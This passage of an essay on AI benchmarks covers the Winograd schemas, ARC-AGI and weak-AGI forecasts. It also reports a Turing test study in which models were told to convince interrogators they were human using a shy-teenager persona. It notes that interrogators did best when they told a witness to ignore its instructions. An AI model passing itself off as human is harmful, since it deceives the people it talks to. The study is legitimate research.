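The order of the top models means little. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first, but it was also one of Tencent's two judges. Under GEMBA, which used a judge from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 came first. Tencent's larger model, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time, came fairly close to the best general models and beat all those that answered without reasoning beforehand.

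Tencent also checked 5,000 translations of text from real use for errors. Its previous model made at least one error of meaning in 56% of them, and the new one reduced this share by 43%, to about 32%. Some of these errors are presumably minor, but Bar-Hillel's argument about the last few cases still has some force, because anyone who needs a fully accurate translation must have a person check it.

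People are not very consistent judges either. Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations, and their scores for a single translation typically differed by about 16 points out of 100. When the annotators compared two translations of the same text, they agreed with a panel of experts only 55% of the time. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also found low agreement, and on some tasks language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. So claims that a machine is slightly better or worse than a human translator deserve little weight, although a gap as large as the one in 2018 would be easy to see.

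### How a Winograd schema works

A program could get Bar-Hillel's sentence right by always taking "pen" to mean a playpen, which makes the sentence a weak test. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that avoids this problem, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators.

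Levesque's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program must decide whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "large" is replaced with "small." The examiner picks one of the two versions at random.

A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will answer "suitcase" both times, so it will be right about "small" and wrong about "large". Its expected score is 50%, as it is for any rule that ignores the word that changes. A program could still use that word without understanding the sentence if the word tends to occur near one of the nouns, so the authors tried to exclude such pairs. For instance, they rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

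Ernest Davis, who had reviewed Hofstadter's chess prediction in the 1990s, wrote most of the published schemas. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recall that he could produce only about three an hour, because a schema's two sentences must differ by a word or two and both sound natural. They also recall assuming that a program could do well only if it could reason with common sense, and that such a program could also do tasks that people considered unique to human intelligence.

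Some researchers disagreed. In February 2011 Hofstadter, who had been wrong about what chess required, wrote to Davis and correctly predicted that people would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" to pass the test without making any progress on understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said the test looked like something a smart graduate student could solve.

### From 58% to 90%

The only contest took place at an AI conference in 2016. Six programs tried a preliminary round of 60 pronoun problems, drawn mostly from books, and the best scored 58%. Most entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and, as Bar-Hillel would have expected, that knowledge was useless on new ones.

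Language models then improved quickly. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first score above chance on the published schemas, 57.1%, to 2018. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, reached 72.5% in May 2019 with a model trained on large amounts of text, and another group reached 90.1% that November, compared with about 95% for people.

The simplest way to use a language model on a schema is to replace the pronoun with each noun and compare the probabilities the model gives the resulting sentences. If "because the trophy is too large" gets a higher probability than "because the suitcase is too large", the answer is the trophy. Nobody has to write down facts about containers. The best systems of 2019 were also trained further on pronoun problems.

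Much of that training came from WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 pronoun problems. Its creators wanted a harder test because programs already did well on the old one without seeming to have common sense. They paid people online to write the problems and used a program to filter out those with obvious statistical clues. But training on WinoGrande also helped a model score 90.1% on the original schemas. Kocijan and colleagues add that WinoGrande's problems are often flawed and do not come close to meeting Levesque's conditions.

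### Leaked answers and surface cues

Some of the schemas were easier than intended. A group led by Paul Trichelair found that 37 of the 273 standard sentences could be answered by simple association. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. But these sentences can't explain the high scores. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%, almost exactly the 2018 result but far below 90%.

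Leaked answers are a more serious problem. The schemas had been online for years, and hundreds of articles had quoted the one about the trophy, so a model's training text could have included the answers. However, a model still scored 89.0% in June 2019 on another collection of schemas, whose test sentences were unpublished. It cannot have memorized those answers, though it could have learned subtler patterns that its training problems shared with the test.

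Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that such patterns, leaked knowledge and lenient scoring explained much of the success. When they changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to remove these advantages, existing models' scores fell significantly. Kocijan and colleagues largely agree, but point out that these experiments were about models with special training on the task, not later models that do well without it.

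Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was natural for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They thought their main mistake was to assume that a computer must resolve pronouns the way people do. Simon and Hofstadter had assumed much the same about chess, but Kocijan and colleagues had more excuse, because they had designed the test to exclude every other method they could think of.

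### Turing's test

Levesque had proposed the schemas partly as a replacement for the Turing test, which he thought was too easy to pass by trickery. In Alan Turing's original 1950 version, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing thought that if interrogators could not tell them apart, nobody would have good grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He predicted that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

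Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this version with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Interrogators chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which they thought was human. A short delay before each of the machine's messages imitated human typing speed.

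The researchers tested two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. The basic instructions told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and included some recent news. The persona instructions added a character to play, a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a period and mostly replies in fewer than five words.

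The two controls were ELIZA and GPT-4o. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules, was included to check that interrogators were paying attention. GPT-4o, an older language model, received only the basic instructions.

| System | Chosen as human, students | Chosen as human, Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
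| LLaMa, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine indistinguishable from a person would be chosen as the human about 50% of the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better in both groups, so interrogators chose it more often than the real person. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) had reported that GPT-4 passed for human 54% of the time in an earlier experiment, where each interrogator talked to only one partner. The version with two partners is harder for a machine to pass, and interrogators had identified older language models in it more than 90% of the time.

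Turing's forecast was easier to satisfy. It required interrogators to be right no more than 70% of the time, so a machine needed to be chosen as the human in only 30% of games. Both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did so even without the persona, about a quarter of a century later than Turing expected. ELIZA came within a few points of that mark among the Prolific volunteers, which suggests the standard was rather low.

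One objection was that, because the persona mattered so much, the people who wrote it deserved the credit. Jones and Bergen reply that a company could train a model to behave this way without instructions, and that being able to take on a role easily is part of a model's ability. This seems right, but the persona also made the test easier. The typical game had eight messages. If half of them came from the machine and each had fewer than five words, the interrogator had fewer than 20 words to judge it by.

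They also argue that superficial tricks cannot be enough to win, since the machine has to seem more human than an actual person. This is less convincing, because the people may not have been trying very hard. One interrogator rejected a real person for having "human imitation vibes". Someone who writes in polite, complete sentences could easily lose to a less knowledgeable machine that uses slang.

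Interrogators mostly asked undemanding questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they wrote something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried this. Ignorance was also a fairly reliable sign that a witness was human, which may explain why the persona included not knowing much. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it was far more capable at nearly everything else. The test therefore measures how human a machine seems, which by 2025 was no longer closely related to what it could do.

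Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer conversations, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers, any of which could change the result. In their experiment, a machine passed a short test with ordinary people, which is the kind of test Turing had described.

### How one method came to do all three

A language model learns by predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or part of a word). Given a piece of text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual next word probability *p*, the error is −ln *p*, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words.

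Training rewards a great deal of knowledge about the world, as long as it helps the model predict text, although nobody tells the model what a playpen is. Suppose the training text contains a French translation of the story about John, and the model has reached the words *La boîte était dans le*. Its error will be smaller if it gives *parc* (playpen) a higher probability than *stylo* (writing pen). It will also predict thousands of other sentences better, about toys, luggage and parking spaces, if its calculations somehow reflect which things fit inside which others.

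All three tasks then become cases of estimating which text is probable. If the text so far is an English passage followed by the label "French:", a probable continuation is a translation. A pronoun problem requires comparing the probabilities of two sentences. If the text is a chat in which one person is a shy 19-year-old, a probable continuation is what such a person would type. Companies also train models further on good answers and on people's ratings, so that the models answer a question instead of, say, continuing with a list of similar questions.

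Bar-Hillel considered giving a machine more of the surrounding text, or an encyclopedia. He had good arguments against both, since context was useless without knowledge and nobody could write down enough knowledge. He missed the possibility that a machine could get its knowledge from text people wrote for other reasons, as a language model does, and use it to interpret a context as long as a book. The forecasts about Go and left turns had failed for a similar reason.

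Hofstadter was surprised that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could do all this, because he had long thought that deep thinking required loops. A reader of the interview pointed out that the model does have a loop in a sense, because each word it produces becomes part of its input for the next one. This lets it build on its earlier work, much as a person does with written notes.

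### What the tasks required

GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, but its success does not refute the claim that conversation requires general intelligence, because unlike Deep Blue it could also do many other things, such as translate, write programs and explain tax rules.

On one reading, the people who made these claims were partly right. They said that language tasks required broad knowledge, and for decades every program without it failed. Machines began to match professional translators and pass for human only when researchers trained them on text about nearly everything. Nobody planned for the winning translation system to write poetry too, but its ability to do so is what one would expect if the tasks depend on the same knowledge.

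On the other reading, the tasks need much less than general intelligence, and the systems that succeeded were broad mainly because of how people built them. Text on every subject was the easiest source to get for the knowledge that translation needs, and the systems happened to learn other things from it too. If so, a system should be able to lose most of its other abilities and still translate.

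The pronoun test supports the second reading. RoBERTa, the model that scored 90.1% in 2019, had learned from general text but could not hold a conversation or write an essay. After its special training, it was useful for little except choosing between two nouns. A model this narrow is enough to refute the claim that resolving pronouns requires general intelligence, and proponents of that claim have given it up.

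Translation is a less clear case. Google Translate in 2018 was a narrow system, yet it was good enough for Hofstadter's friend and his Danish correspondent. So everyday translation doesn't need general intelligence, but neither Bar-Hillel nor Hofstadter had said that it did. The best systems for professional-level translation are still general models, though Tencent's results suggest that a small specialized model can come close to that level. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026), on English–Turkish scientific texts, reports that a specially trained model with 4 billion parameters beat the general model GPT-5.2 at correcting translations with a glossary. Both models were still much worse than human experts at following the experts' terminology.

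However, such specialized models usually start out as general language models and may keep some of their other abilities. Even a model that could only translate would need information about the world, such as the fact that toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Hardly anyone in 1960 considered a system that used broad knowledge for one narrow task. Bar-Hillel's claim that translation requires such knowledge therefore looks correct, although his forecast was wrong and the stronger claim that translation requires general intelligence is in serious doubt.

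Conversation best supports the first reading, since only broad systems have passed even the five-minute test. But a clever enough narrow program might also pass if most interrogators only want to chat about their day and the machine can pretend to know very little. A weeks-long test in which experts could ask for anything a person can do in writing would be much harder to pass this way. It would also come close to requiring general intelligence by definition, as Shapiro's broadest sense of interpreting an image does.

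## Tests designed so that narrow skill would not be enough, 2019 to 2026

The programs that succeeded at chess, Go and the pronoun test could do little else. In response, some people designed tests that a narrow program should not be able to pass. These tests either used problems of a kind the system had never practiced or required one system to succeed at several unrelated tasks.

### Skill and intelligence

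The AI researcher François Chollet made the best-known case for testing AI systems on unfamiliar problems in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He criticized the habit of judging systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. He argued that experimenters can raise that skill as far as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. IBM's engineers wrote chess knowledge into Deep Blue, and DeepMind trained AlphaGo on millions of games. Their skill at those games is little evidence of how either program would handle a game it had never seen.

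Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of the definition written as a dialogue, quotes him as calling intelligence a process and skill the output of that process. Without the weights that Chollet gave to different tasks, his formula is roughly

intelligence = the average over many tasks of G / (P + E).

P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the relevant experience it had while learning. G is the generalization difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond that knowledge and experience.

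Suppose two programs learn a new card game and end up equally good at it. Both start with 2 units of relevant knowledge, and G is 5 for both. One needs 8 units of practice and the other needs 98. The quick learner gets 5 / (2 + 8) = 0.5 and the slow one gets 5 / (2 + 98) = 0.05, so on this task the quick learner is ten times as intelligent, despite their equal skill. A third program with a complete strategy written into it would have nothing left to generalize, so its G and its intelligence would both be 0, however well it played.

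Chollet based these quantities on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general method can calculate that length, so the formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests than as a way to score systems.

One of the speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. This seems right, because an elderly judge who learns slowly but knows a great deal would do badly on Chollet's measure, and few people would call her unintelligent.

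### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people have almost from birth, for example that objects hold together and that some are bigger than others.

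Here is a simple puzzle in the same style, with letters for colors and dots for empty cells:

```
             Input        Output

Example 1    R . B B      . . B B
             . . B .      . . B .
             . . . .      . . . .

Example 2    R R . .      R R . .
             R R . B      R R . .
             . . . B      . . . .

Test         G . . Y      ?
             G . Y Y
             . . . .
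```

After the first example, the rule could be "keep the blue shape", "keep the shape on the right", "delete single cells" or "keep the largest shape". In the second example, the red shape on the left is kept and a blue shape of two cells is removed, which leaves only "keep the largest shape". The answer to the test is therefore the yellow shape alone. The test grid has no blue or red, so memorizing a fact about those colors would not help.

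A narrow program can try to solve such puzzles by brute force. A programmer writes a list of small operations, such as finding the shapes, counting their cells or deleting a shape, and the program tries sequences of them until one reproduces all the examples. A list of 100 operations gives a million three-step sequences, which a computer can check quickly, but a trillion six-step sequences.

People find the puzzles fairly easy but not trivial. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University gave 800 of them to ordinary people, who on average solved 76% of the easier half and 64% of the harder half.

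### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, announced a contest called the ARC Prize. To win its Grand Prize, a system had to score 85% without internet access. The best entry that year reached 53.5%, according to the organizers, and no one won the Grand Prize.

Two weeks after the contest results, ARC Prize published scores for o3, a new model from OpenAI. It was one of the first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. It scored 75.7% at about $20 per task, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model earlier that year, had scored about 5%. Chollet called the result a genuine advance but said passing the test did not amount to AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

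In 2019 he had made a stronger claim, that the test could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems rather than use what one already knows. *PotARCin* (2026) uses ARC-AGI-1, which reasoning models have now nearly mastered, to examine whether a solver that fills in the right grid has acquired a rule it can reuse on closely related problems.

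ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but made the puzzles harder to solve by trying combinations. ARC Prize described it as "resistant to brute force" and added, "Scale is not enough." Untrained people could solve all of its tasks, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24%. The leading commercial model that December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, according to Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026* (2026). ARC Prize (2025) concluded that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI".

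A year later, four teams passed 85%. The winning side's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports that the researcher Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% and won the contest's first Grand Prize.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | The ARChitects, contest winners | 53.5% | – |
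| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, cheaper setting | 75.7% | about $20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | NVARC, contest winners | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | 91.25% | – |

The contest entries and the commercial models faced different sets of hidden puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

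Some quite narrow systems did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network. It searches for the short program that best accounts for the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Both results are far below 85%, but they show that narrow skill can solve some of these puzzles. If Chen's system turns out to be useless for anything else, a narrow system has already mastered them.

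### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the grid pairs with 135 small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the test, the player must explore the game, build a model of how it works, decide what to aim for, and plan how to get there. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by bumping into them. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people solved every game.

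The score depends on how many actions the player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If a person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the machine gets 1% for the level, not 10%. Later levels count for more. Only moves that change the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. The score is closer to Chollet's definition than a plain percentage would be, because each action is a unit of experience, but it doesn't account for anything the machine learned before the game started.

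A machine's score also depends on which human player it is compared with. At launch this was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder, but by September ARC Prize was using the median among players who finished the level. If the second-best player needs 14 actions and the median player 20, a machine that takes 20 actions scores 49% on the launch standard and 100% on the later one.

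In the first results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came top with 0.37%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.25% each, so even doubling the scores would have left them all below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) reports that their successors, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, were still below 1% when ARC Prize studied 160 of their games. Chollet said in April that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

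The improvement came within five months. On September 3, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### Why GPT-6 Astra had two scores

The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's inputs, tools and memory during a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it shows the model the state of the game, receives a move and shows the result. One run can last hundreds of frames.

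With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model may reason at length before each move, but only the notes it writes carry over to the next request. Suppose it works out that stepping on a blue tile rotates a wall, which opens a passage two moves later. If it writes down only "go to the blue tile", it will have to work out the rest again when it gets there.

With the Provider Adapter harness, the model keeps its earlier reasoning in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation becomes too long for the model to process, a feature called compaction condenses it. OpenAI had already used both features with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that they let the model finish all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

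ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for six settings, which control how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
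| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with the adapter, but it mattered a great deal with the Standard harness. There, the setting with the most reasoning also cost the least, probably because a model that gets a game wrong wastes many moves on it. Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

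Astra was also still far from human efficiency in cost. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts.

Which score is fairer depends on the purpose. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so it is better for comparing them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The proper comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a large jump. But the adapter is closer to the conditions of the human players, who remembered their reasoning between moves, so 99.9% seems more relevant to whether Astra can learn these games as people do.

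Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher view, that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimization. That criticism applies to a harness written for a particular game. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the strategy evidently came from the people who wrote the harness. The adapter Astra used supplies memory but no strategy for any game, and Astra had to work out the rules itself.

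It did so partly by inventing a shorthand. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes, in order, to two colored mechanisms. Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had been wrong to expect action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

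Later models widened the lead over the spring results without closing the gap between the harnesses. Faisal gives the scores that ARC Prize published in December 2026, including those of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had launched on November 17 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026):

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
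| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Gemini's gap of almost 48 points is larger than either of OpenAI's, so keeping earlier reasoning benefits software from more than one company.

### Whether each new version concedes that the last one failed

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize disagreed, writing "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop added that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It pointed out that its games are small, have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

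The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims made for language models, took a similar view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks. He thought the main question was how robust Astra's ability to build such models of a game would be.

A sceptic can object that ARC Prize has three times released a test with AGI in its name, seen a machine pass it, said that the machine lacked something, and released another test. On this view, each new version is an admission that the previous one did not measure general intelligence.

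ARC Prize answers that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. It calls this gap "definitionally a moving target", so each advance in AI requires a new test of whatever remains. It also says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". If so, the caveat about Astra was not an after-the-fact excuse.

This is a good defense of the second and third versions but a less convincing one of the first, because a test that can "measure" general fluid intelligence ought to give high scores only to systems that have it. Either o3 had a good deal of general fluid intelligence in December 2024, or a system could pass the test without much of it. Chollet's remarks about o3's failures on easy puzzles suggest he believed the latter.

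His own definition explains how that could happen. The formula divides by knowledge and experience, but an ARC-AGI-1 score isn't adjusted for either, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much relevant experience a commercial model has had. Once a puzzle format is famous, companies can train models on thousands of similar puzzles to make them skilled at that format, just as others built programs skilled at chess. A new format makes that earlier training less useful for a while. Replacing the test therefore means admitting that the old puzzles no longer separate intelligence from practice, but not that the definition was wrong.

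*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a deeper objection, that Chollet's approach may tie AGI so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the tests measure aptitude for those puzzles. The move to games partly answers this, since Astra had to discover goals as well as rules, but playing a game on a small grid is still very different from running a shop.

Chollet suggested in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This gives the series a clear stopping point, although it depends on how inventive the designers are. *ARC Prize 2025* repeated that every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

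The next version may not fit this rule. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, and that it will test the creation of genuinely new ideas. It will continue the series if ordinary people can easily do its tasks. But if most of them would fail, a machine's failure would no longer show a gap between AI and ordinary human ability, and the sceptic's complaint would be much stronger.

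### A bundle of tests for one system

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, took the other approach to ruling out narrow skill. One of its questions asks when somebody will announce the first "weakly general AI". A single system must meet four criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person is supposed to manage easily:

1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for fooling judges in written conversation that no program ever won.
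2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as WinoGrande.
3. It matches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admission exam, from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages. In 2016 this took a score of 600.
4. It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

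The system must also be unified. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress during the game. This requirement rules out four narrow programs presented as one system.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He listed GPT-4.5 as passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

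The SAT is the safest of these. GPT-4 scored 700 in OpenAI's own tests in 2023. GPT-3 is a poor choice for the schemas because it got only about 78% on WinoGrande. Later models have done better. The Turing test is the most doubtful. GPT-4.5 fooled volunteers who mostly made small talk for five minutes, whereas Loebner judges tried to expose the machine and had asked earlier chatbots Winograd schemas. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four parts because it is the only one with an opponent.

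The Atari part is difficult because it limits practice, which Chollet calls experience (E), to a hundred hours. That is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, while researchers usually let a program train on 200 million frames of an Atari game. Astra's success at learning unfamiliar games from few actions suggests that a general model could now learn the game within this limit. However, *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires well-timed jumps, whereas the games in ARC-AGI-3 wait for the player to move.

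A system could meet all four criteria without being very general, because it could be trained for each published test. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the hypothetical example of training a language model such as GPT-5 further on SAT questions, pronoun problems and the Atari game. The result would be a single network that could explain its answers, but the extra training would probably make it worse at dissimilar tasks.

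### Why the forecast moved later

The median forecast on Metaculus has repeatedly moved later, even though scores on most benchmarks rose sharply over the same period. It was once October 18, 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a page on a separate betting site. By August 2025 it was April 2027, and by July 2026 it was August 2028.

Forecasters do not have to give reasons, so the cause of the forecast's movement has to be inferred. Part of the movement is due to the event not having happened yet. In August 2025 the median was 20 months away. If forecasters thought the event equally likely in every month until it happened, then eleven months later, with nothing announced, the median would again be 20 months away, in March 2028. That accounts for 11 of the 16 months by which the forecast moved.

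The remaining five months probably have more to do with the rules than with doubts about AI in general. Higher scores in mathematics do not help a system that has already passed the SAT part. That left an adversarial Turing test, a 1980s video game and the requirement that one system do everything. A trader on the betting site cited the game and the single-system rule as reasons for betting against 2025. Companies also have little commercial reason to enter a flagship model for these tests, and even if a model could pass them all, the question would stay open until somebody ran them.

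The July forecast also came before Astra. A forecaster who had seen only that spring's ARC-AGI-3 scores had good reason to think that general models still could not learn an unfamiliar game quickly.

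## Mathematics and programming, 2016 to 2026

Software can check a mathematical proof line by line and test a program by running it. This makes success easier to establish in these fields than in housework or conversation. Forecasters have also put dates on milestones in both fields since 2016, so their errors can be measured.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Each respondent estimated when machines would be able to do a few of 32 tasks. Some named the years by which a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing the task, and others gave the chances that a machine could do it within 10, 20 and 50 years. The published date for each task is the median estimate of when that chance would reach 50%. AI Impacts ran a larger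 version of the survey in 2023, and most of the dates were earlier than in the first.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for the prizes in a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. Forecasters entered probabilities for the best score any program would reach on several tests by each June through 2025. One test was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions.

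In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The most recent forecasts concern the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before a proof appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

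| Milestone | Forecasters | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of *Angry Birds* | Researchers, 2016 | 2019 | Late, still behind people in a 2023 test |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Researchers, 2016 | 2022 | Late, not clearly done by 2026 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | Researchers, 2016 | 2024 | 2021 |
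| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | Researchers, 2016 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | Researchers, 2016 | about 2060 | Partly done by 2026 |
| Reach the MATH score expected for June 2025 | Hypermind, 2021 | 2025 | About reached in June 2022 |
| Olympiad gold | Experts, 2022 | 2030 | 2025 |
| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | 2025 |
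| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Forecasters, 2026 | 2035 | Formally checked proof in 2026 |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis with AI help | Tao | 2050 | Formally checked proof in 2026 |

The Putnam is an annual mathematics contest for North American university students. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model it had built for mathematics scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. A prover built by the company Axiom later solved all twelve problems of the 2025 contest, though some took it longer than the time students were allowed.

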